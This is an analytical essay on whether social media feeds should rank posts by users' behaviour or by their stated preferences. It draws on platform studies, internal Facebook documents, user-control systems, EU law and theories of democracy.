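Large platforms have asked users about individual posts for years, and several now let people edit a list of their interests or describe in a sentence what they want to see. The platforms can test these signals on far more people than the prototypes reached. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own papers and announcements or from leaked Facebook documents, and very little from independent tests. It covers how much people use an app, how satisfied they say they are and, in a few cases, the quality of political posts. None of it measures whether survey-based ranking or user controls changed anyone's political opinions or affective polarisation.

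### What the industry learned from asking

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people representing seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. It cites public statements or leaked documents for some points. Others rest on what participants said about unnamed platforms, and outsiders can't check those statements.

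Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its model's predictions correlated at about 0.2 with users' answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers. A live feed based on such weak predictions would match what people say they want much less closely than the Twitter audit's timeline did. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

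Workshop participants had seen answers differ widely depending on whether a survey asked if people liked a post or if it was "good for the world". "Worth your time" turned out to be an easy standard to meet, and on five-point scales most people chose 4 or 5. YouTube at one point used a scale with mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Platforms also tested survey wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because its answers correlated with misinformation. A ranking that uses such a question reflects the company's choice of question as well as users' answers.

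### Facebook's "meaningful" interactions and posts bad for the world

In 2018 Facebook reorganised its ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Despite the name, it still ranked posts by engagement, moving them up if they were predicted to get comments or shares. Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues compare users with and without the change. The change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Its effects on whether the feed seemed relevant, or showed people who mattered to the user, were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the changes and a group held back from them for six months. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any extra weight for predicted comments and shares.

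Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. A 2020 internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, had fewer "good" ratings and more "bad" ones than average. This correlation doesn't show that the ranking caused the pattern. According to another document, Facebook meant the question to support models that would push down posts people found unpleasant. The 2020 analysis doesn't show how such a model affected people's feeds or their use of Facebook.

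Two other internal tests come closer to measuring what a stated signal does to political content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The second test, in a document from 2022, used "lightweight negative feedback", such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, adding a prediction of dislike to the ranking had these effects:

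| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Users say a post is worth their time | +3.3% |
| Users say it helps them understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Users say it leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content | −8 to −10% |

These two tests are among the best evidence that stated signals can improve the political posts people see on a working platform. Both added a signal to an otherwise unchanged ranking, so neither tested a feed built on stated preferences alone. The figures also don't show whose posts disappeared from feeds. In the Twitter audit, hostility fell mainly because people rejected attacks on their own side, and Facebook's averages could hide the same pattern.

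### Satisfaction surveys at YouTube and Kuaishou

YouTube ranked videos by clicks alone until 2012, when it began to count viewing time as well. It later added surveys about individual videos, and a 2019 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues confirms that it used predicted survey answers in its ranking. YouTube has also asked people about the homepage as a whole, and the possible answers included complaints about the mix, such as too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new channels.

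The clearest YouTube result in the workshop paper comes from using quality labels rather than surveys. Three weeks after YouTube began demoting videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Similarly, Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality controls were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a short test made the lower-quality feed look better for the business than it turned out to be.

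Li, He and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of training a ranking system on survey answers in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. They worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen. Users can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears in about 0.5% of views, and users answer it in fewer than 2% of those, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

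There are so few survey answers that the behavioural data would normally outweigh them, so Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data cannot change. This part of the model learns to predict which of two videos a user would find more satisfying and nudges the main ranking towards the same order, while the main ranking also continues to learn from behaviour.

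They tested the system for a week in two settings within the app:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Viewing time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, an extra 0.40% is about 14 seconds a day. Satisfaction and use rose together, so a platform can rank partly by stated preferences without losing viewers, at least for a week.

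The survey's design makes this agreement more likely. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away immediately never answer it. Li and colleagues validated the survey by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and reacted more than usual. This is reasonable evidence that people answered sensibly, but a survey that detected regret about compulsive viewing would have done worse on the same check. The question also covers only the viewer's immediate experience, and someone can be satisfied with a video that insults their opponents. Li and colleagues did not measure the quality of the videos or anyone's opinions.

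In this literature, "satisfaction" can refer to what users do rather than what they say. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which builds on the same system, uses only behavioural measures as its "user satisfaction metrics": retention, time in the app, viewing, likes, follows, forwards and comments.

### Lists of interests that users can edit

In December 2025, Instagram gave all its US users a control for Reels called "Your Algorithm". RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel where people can add or remove interests and see sample videos for each. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, gave a reason for such tools in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* appears to reproduce. He wrote that people feel less agency as software gets better at predicting what they want, and that feeds now consist mostly of posts from accounts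 they never chose to follow. The control reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people still could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

Facebook introduced its own plain-language algorithm controls in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can type what they want to see into a chatbot prompt. After they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it.

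Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system Meta built for these controls:

1. A language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words.
2. The system keeps an interest only if at least three past actions support it.
3. The user sees part of the list and can remove entries or add new ones.
4. For an added interest, the system searches for matching videos, raises them in the ranking and can reserve a place for them near the top.
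5. It counts the matching videos the user has seen, so that one request does not flood the feed.

When 393 users checked 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. For 41% of the interests they rejected, they said they had viewed such content without being interested in it. These made up almost 5% of all the interests checked, even though the system had already dropped those with too little supporting activity. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports related errors from a survey of thousands of US users of a video platform, including outdated interests and interests based on sporadic activity.

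Among Instagram users who went on to watch more than ten videos, 79.6% of the average user's new requests were followed by at least one matching video later the same day. In a randomised test, switching off all the mechanisms that act on a request lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 79.6% suggests that about 46% of requests would have been followed by a matching video anyway, although the two measures use slightly different definitions. A separate AI model, whose judgements closely matched people's, rated 87.2% of the matching videos it checked as on topic.

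People liked 11.55% of the requested videos, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they watched the requested videos for 10% less time and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds. Ranking by viewing time alone would tend to show fewer of these videos, while ranking by likes would show more. The comparison was not randomised, and the videos may have differed in length or subject.

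All these figures come from Meta, and they measure whether people got videos on the topics they asked for, not which political views those videos expressed. Suppose a user who mostly watches conservative commentary adds "immigration", and Meta's filters for sensitive topics accept it. One of the system's search methods finds videos that match the topic and also appeal to people with similar viewing habits, so it could easily return more conservative videos about immigration. The slant would come from the user's past behaviour, since the user asked only for a topic. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

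### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

Meta stores the interests people remove separately from those it infers, so according to Guo and colleagues later viewing cannot put a removed interest back on the list. Someone who removes celebrity gossip can still be shown gossip videos, however, because the ordinary ranking keeps learning from what people watch and the standard filter misses some related videos. In a randomised test, pushing down similar videos as well reduced the reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after four weeks, relative to the standard filter. Without the underlying rate, outsiders can't tell how often removed topics come back.

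An interest that a user adds may lose its effect more easily. If someone adds foreign affairs and then skips every video on the subject, the entry stays on the list, but its boost in the ranking is temporary. After an initial period, the system fetches more matching videos only if the user's recent views of such videos exceed a threshold. The user's viewing therefore probably regains some influence over how far the system follows the request.

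Platforms promise less for other controls. Facebook weighs written instructions alongside behaviour, and TikTok, as Trattner notes, says its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to a Ukrainian overview of these tools by Сизов (2026), *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*. An expiry date suits someone avoiding football results until they have watched the match, but someone who never wants to see a subject again has to keep repeating the request.

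Trattner thinks a "show less" setting can adapt to users' behaviour, but that an explicit removal or pause should last its full term unless the user changes it. He proposes testing whether excluded topics return early and whether "show less" makes topics appear less often than in a suitable baseline. He accepts that these tests would show whether a control works as promised but not whether it reduces polarisation.

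### Outside tests and the number of users

There is little independent evidence on how user controls affect feeds. Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes a review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, of the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy identified nine common types but did not test them, and he concluded that there is "little understanding" of how they alter people's feeds. Guo and colleagues cite a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study whose title calls YouTube's controls "ineffective". That study predates the editable lists, so outsiders would have to test those separately.

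Most platforms at the 2023 workshop reported that no more than a few per cent of users used the older controls, apart from following accounts. One platform increased use up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Guo and colleagues do not report how many people edit their lists, and their delivery results cover only those who do. If 2% of users edited their lists, the other 98% would still have a feed based on behaviour, even if the control worked perfectly.

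People who use controls may also be trying to change what others see. Cunningham and colleagues write that some users block or report content strategically, and that platforms limit the influence of these signals in response. Randomly sampled surveys are harder to manipulate because users cannot choose when to answer one.

Defaults have a much larger effect than optional settings. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure cleanly measures what people want, since many may never have thought about the setting.

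### Wanting a chronological feed and using one

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that, when asked about feeds in general, 46% of Americans prefer chronological ones and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered what appears to be the same poll on 30 August, adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age.

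Sky TG24 suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and come to appreciate it. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, and younger people may both like these feeds and use social media more for other reasons. A poll taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. The poll also measured preferences for a type of feed, and someone who prefers a chronological feed in principle may never have used one for long.

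Far fewer people have switched to a date-ordered feed than say they want one. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. About a quarter of the volunteers in Gauthier's later trial on X had done so, but they may not represent all users. Some people who say they want date order may not know the option exists, or the app may keep returning them to the default.

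Platforms have a commercial reason not to switch users to a chronological feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. They did not necessarily like the feed less, since, as in Kleinberg's model, someone may prefer a feed partly because it is easier to stop using.

### Inferred and requested personalisation in law

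European law comes close to separating inferred from requested personalisation, but it instead distinguishes recommenders by whether they use profiling. As Trattner summarises the Digital Services Act, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their interests. A plain chronological feed meets that requirement, but a feed that combines a written request with predictions from behaviour would not. Neither article requires a platform to follow a request when the user's later behaviour contradicts it. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further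 by recommending that users' feedback have lasting effects. Jungco (2026) reports in *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* that Australia has proposed a simpler choice between an algorithmic feed and one limited to accounts the user follows. That would give legal weight to the user's choice of accounts, but not to more detailed requests about what those accounts post.

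## Effects on the quality of public debate

A law that lets people switch off an algorithm protects each user's choice of feed. But public debate depends on what millions of people read and write at the same time, so a feed that suits its reader can still make the debate worse.

In a good debate, people give reasons, treat opponents civilly and get their facts right. They also share enough knowledge to discuss the same events, and they hear views other than their own. A change to a feed can improve one of these and damage another. In Guess's trial, for example, Facebook users given a chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources.

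### Measuring a good debate

Reasons are the hardest of the five to measure. Software can scan a post's wording for signs of reasoning, as two of Stray's ranking methods do, and Facebook has asked users whether political posts lead to useful discussions. Neither the software nor the survey shows whether anyone answered an opponent's argument.

Civility is easier to measure, because software can count insults and researchers can ask users how hostile a network feels. William Brady's team did both in its Bluesky trial, analysing about 20 million posts and surveying participants every week, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). But a count of hostile posts can treat all conflict as bad. Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* distinguishes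 constructive conflict, which can be part of important social change, from destructive conflict, in which positions harden around identity. If a protester makes a good argument rudely, a filter that removes rude posts may remove the argument too.

Researchers assess accuracy by measuring either how reliable the posts in circulation are or what people believe, and the two can differ. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined online tracking data with two large surveys that followed Americans over time, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. He found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is a reason not to assume that people believe the false posts they see. However, he studied how much people used the platforms, not how the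 platforms ranked posts, so one ranking could still be worse than another.

Quizzes can test whether people know the same facts, and in Beam's experiment personalised news had a negative direct effect on knowledge. Counting people's contact with opposing views doesn't show what kind of contact it is. In the Twitter audit, the engagement timeline showed left-leaning users more content from the right and made them like the right less. Brookings' *How social media platforms can reduce polarization* recommends showing people more positive contact between the parties, because algorithms tend to favour hostile content.

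### One feed under four theories of democracy

How much each requirement matters depends on what one expects of citizens. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) takes those expectations from theories of democracy and asks what kind of recommender would serve each theory.

Liberal theories put individual freedom first. On this view, citizens mainly need to vote, so they may read or watch what they like, even if that is mostly entertainment, as long as they know enough by election time and the media alert them to crises. A recommender may give popular views more space, but it must not deliberately exclude any opinion.

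According to participatory theories, citizens should be active in politics. They need background information and a fair picture of the main views in society, with each view represented in proportion to its support, whether or not they would have chosen this material themselves. A recommender may nudge a sports fan towards political news. Emotional or even activist language is welcome if it gets people involved.

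In deliberative theories, citizens should test their opinions against other people's, opposing views should get equal space, and the tone should be calm and reasoned. Personal data could even help, because a recommender can use data about someone's beliefs to find arguments she has not yet heard. Helberger also touches on critical theories, in which marginalised voices take priority and demands for civility are suspect because they can silence those voices.

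Helberger wrote about recommenders run by news organisations and did not compare ranking by clicks with ranking by what users say they want. The table applies her standards to the findings on Twitter, X and Facebook.

| Theory | Ranking by behaviour | Ranking by statements |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Passes only if behaviour reflects what users want. Twitter's users rated its choice of political tweets below the chronological one. | Passes, even for users who ask for no politics, if they can get election news elsewhere. |
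| Participatory | Anger may mobilise people, but the most active users gain extra influence, and X's algorithm shows fewer posts from news organisations. | Fails for users who ask for no politics, because they lose background information along with the insults. |
| Deliberative | Showed some Twitter users more opposing views, but in an angrier tone. | Produced a calmer timeline with fewer opposing views. |
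| Critical | Facebook ranked posts by friends of other races below equally wanted posts. | Should correct that bias, but helps marginalised groups only if users want to hear from them. |

Neither of Twitter's two timelines meets the deliberative standard. The stated-preference timeline has a better tone but gives users less contact with the other side than the engagement timeline does, so a researcher who measured only one of these qualities would choose a timeline that falls short on the other.

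The choice between ranking by clicks and ranking by stated preferences matters most under the liberal standard, which gives the most weight to what users want. Even an accurate guess about what users want, based on their behaviour, can fall short of this standard, since Helberger thinks liberals should be suspicious of selections that users can neither understand nor influence. Giving people what they want is not the main goal under the other theories, so a better way of measuring preferences would not satisfy a deliberative democrat.

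*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests that separate platforms, rather than a single feed, might serve political discussion, entertainment and contact with friends. Someone could then use a liberal feed most evenings and a deliberative one before an election, but the people who most need the deliberative feed may be the least likely to use it.

### Wishes for one's own feed and for everyone's

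Someone who asks for fewer angry posts may want fewer in her own feed or fewer on the whole platform. Facebook has asked users both whether a post is "worth your time," which concerns the person answering, and whether it is "good for the world," which concerns everyone.

For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2023), the psychologist Steve Rathje and his colleagues surveyed 511 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated several kinds of content on whether each goes viral and whether it should, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

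Survey respondents believed that divisive, negative and highly emotional content, moral outrage and misinformation go viral but should not. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but usually does not. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Guilty as Charged*, Rathje described the gaps between what does and what should go viral as very large, and the differences between the parties as very small. Republicans were slightly less worried about misinformation and conspiracy theories.

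The agreement comes partly from the labels. Hardly anyone will defend "misinformation", and two people can agree that it should not spread even if each considers the other's favourite website an example of it. When users in the Twitter audit were asked about actual tweets, they kept nearly all the attacks on their opponents. Both sets of answers could be sincere, since a person may want less hostility in general and still think a particular attack is deserved.

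Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, call it a paradox that widely shared content is often not widely liked. They consider three explanations: people may secretly want divisive content, people may share it to win approval, or a small minority may do most of the sharing. For the third, Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. This explanation, if right, would remove most of the paradox, because the people who dislike the content would mostly not be the ones sharing it.

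People can also want something for themselves that they would not want everyone to have. Suppose a town of 100 people is evenly split over closing a road to traffic. Each side finds the other's posts annoying and can mute them. Muting gives a resident 2 points of comfort. It also leaves her less informed, which makes the town's decision slightly worse and takes 0.05 points from every resident, including her.

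Each resident gains 2 points by muting the other side and loses only 0.05 from their own muting, so all 100 do it. Together, their muting takes 100 × 0.05 = 5 points from each resident, which leaves everyone 3 points worse off than if nobody had muted anyone. A resident could reasonably mute the other side and also vote for a rule against muting. Ranking by behaviour would not solve this, because residents who kept skipping the other side's posts would soon stop receiving them.

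The example assumes that the other side's posts are informative. If they are mostly insults, the town loses little by muting them. Helberger adds that a marginalised group may benefit from a space of its own, where its members can find allies and the courage to speak out.

A platform could act on collective preferences by surveying people about what everyone should see. Facebook came close to this when, according to Rathje, it ranked reliable news sources higher just before presidential elections and then changed the ranking back. That fits the liberal view that people need more information before a vote. But if a platform used such a survey all year, the majority would decide what the minority reads. Bridging-based ranking limits that power by requiring approval from both sides, though it does not protect a group too small to count as a side.

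### How writers respond to ranking

Ranking by readers' preferences, personal or collective, can only select from the posts that people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have studied whether ranking changes readers but have neglected how it changes the supply. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and as the people who post learn which ones, the posts available to everyone gradually change.

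Suppose 20% of posts are angry, and ranking gives an angry post twice the audience of a calm one. Angry posts then make up a third of what people see. If writers copy that mix, a third of new posts will be angry, and the same ranking will raise their share of what people see to half. A researcher who then gave a few readers an unranked feed would find that ranking had raised the share of angry posts from a third to a half. The comparison would miss the earlier rise from 20% to a third, because the unranked feed would also contain the extra angry posts that writers produced in response to ranking.

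Clementson cites Guess's and Gauthier's trials, whose results differed. By his argument, weak or mixed effects on readers could coexist with a serious effect on the supply of posts. The trials do not test this argument, because the people who read participants' posts kept their old feeds. The same limit applies to Brady's finding that people on an engagement-based Bluesky feed did not significantly change how they posted, since their posts presumably earned much the same rewards as before.

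The evidence that the rewards exist is stronger. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about the writer's own side. But a research summary republished by WordDisk reports that uncivil posts generally reduced lawmakers' visibility, particularly at the ideological extremes. Both findings could be right, since a politician can attack opponents without being rude, but the second suggests that not every kind of hostility is rewarded.

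Writers have not completely adapted to ranking. Rathje and Van Bavel note that politicians post more about their own side than about their opponents, even though attacks on opponents spread further. Politicians may have other aims, such as keeping donors or appearing likeable, or they may not know what ranking favours. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes YouTube creators adjusting their videos to suit the algorithm without knowing what it rewards. The paper recommends giving creators accurate information about what affects their ranking. This would help public debate only if the ranking rewarded content worth producing.

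Experiments with rewards come closest to testing Clementson's mechanism. *Research shows it is possible to reward social media users for sharing accurate information* (Anderson, Ceylan and Wood, 2023) reports that people began to share more accurate information once the rewards changed. According to Nieman Journalism Lab's version of the article, the changes included paying people. The result therefore shows that people respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that a new ranking would be enough of an incentive.

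Likes are a more realistic reward. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, cite research in which teenagers and young adults often deleted posts that got too few positive reactions. They report that feedback about trust reduces misinformation. A statement of trust is closer to a considered judgement than a like is, so this finding offers some evidence of how writers might respond to stated signals. The evidence is limited because trusting a post is not the same as wanting to see more like it, and people may trust whatever their own side tells them.

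Ranking can also affect how much people write. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), which discusses LinkedIn and Instagram, proposes ranking feeds partly to bring creators more responses, on the assumption that creators who find value in a platform keep posting. More posts do not always improve political debate. Margolin and Wang use "propagation hunting" to describe platforms encouraging certain users to produce large numbers of potentially harmful messages. The two authors would require people to attest that a post is true before it could spread widely, a rule that does not depend on what readers do or say they want.

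None of these studies ranked posts by what readers said they wanted, so we can only infer how writers would adapt to such a ranking. Writers can count their likes but could not see survey answers, so they would have to learn what the ranking favors from changes in their reach, probably more slowly. If readers judged posts as they did in the Twitter audit, a writer could keep attacking the other party as long as only her own side saw it, and would gain little from addressing an argument to her opponents.

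### What behaviour captures that statements miss

The strongest practical argument for behavioural signals is that there are so many of them. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), about 42 million people use X each day and write some 400 million posts, of which any one person reads a few hundred. Platforms can record behaviour as soon as people see a post, whereas surveys could never cover so many posts, least of all in the first hour after a political event, when nobody has answered any questions about it.

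More engagement data reduces random error but not bias. If people spend time on angry posts and later regret it, recording another billion views will give a more precise estimate of what holds their attention, but not of what they want to see. Detecting this bias requires a small survey of the kind Agan and colleagues propose.

Ranking by behaviour also requires no extra effort from users. Few people use the controls that platforms offer, so a feed based only on stated preferences would leave most people with the company's default. With behavioural ranking, people who have no time to edit a list of interests still influence their feeds by what they watch.

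People who watch quietly have less influence than those who comment and share. Rathje and Van Bavel report that the vast majority of people disapprove of divisive tweets, while the small group who often interact with politicians on Twitter, and who share most political posts, approve of them. Surveying people at random would reduce this imbalance. Among behavioural signals, viewing time is less affected by it than replies or shares.

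People also have interests they will not admit to. A loyal party member with doubts might watch interviews with the other side's candidates but never tell her friends or a pollster that she wants to. Rathje and Van Bavel cite evidence that people pay attention to a more politically diverse range of information than they share. A feed ranked by what she watches might therefore show her more of the other side than one ranked by her public reactions or stated wishes.

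The reply is partly about privacy. Helberger draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that new ideas need some freedom from observation to grow. If the party member knows that the app records what she watches, she may not open the interview at all. Viewing is also an unclear sign of what people want. People stare at car crashes without wanting to see more of them, and Rathje and Van Bavel point out that 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, though their behaviour suggests otherwise.

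Ranking by behaviour may benefit public debate most by showing users things they would never request. Gray (2026), in *How social media users get their news*, reports that in a long-running study of Australian social media users, people who said they avoided the news still came across major events repeatedly in memes, hot takes, call-outs and comment threads. A feed that applied a "no news" request literally would have removed much of this material. Jonathan Stray, who led the trial of five ranking methods, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Can Social Media Help Depolarize Divided Nations* that news chosen by algorithms seems no less ideologically diverse than news chosen by people.

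Someone can learn from a meme that a minister has resigned without learning why, so memes help with shared facts more than with reasons. The tone and number of opposing views that engagement ranking brings in are also unreliable. Neither the Twitter audit nor the later audit of X found that the algorithm showed right-leaning accounts a larger share of posts from the left. A rule such as Stray's Add News method can supply a range of views whether or not users click on them or ask for them.
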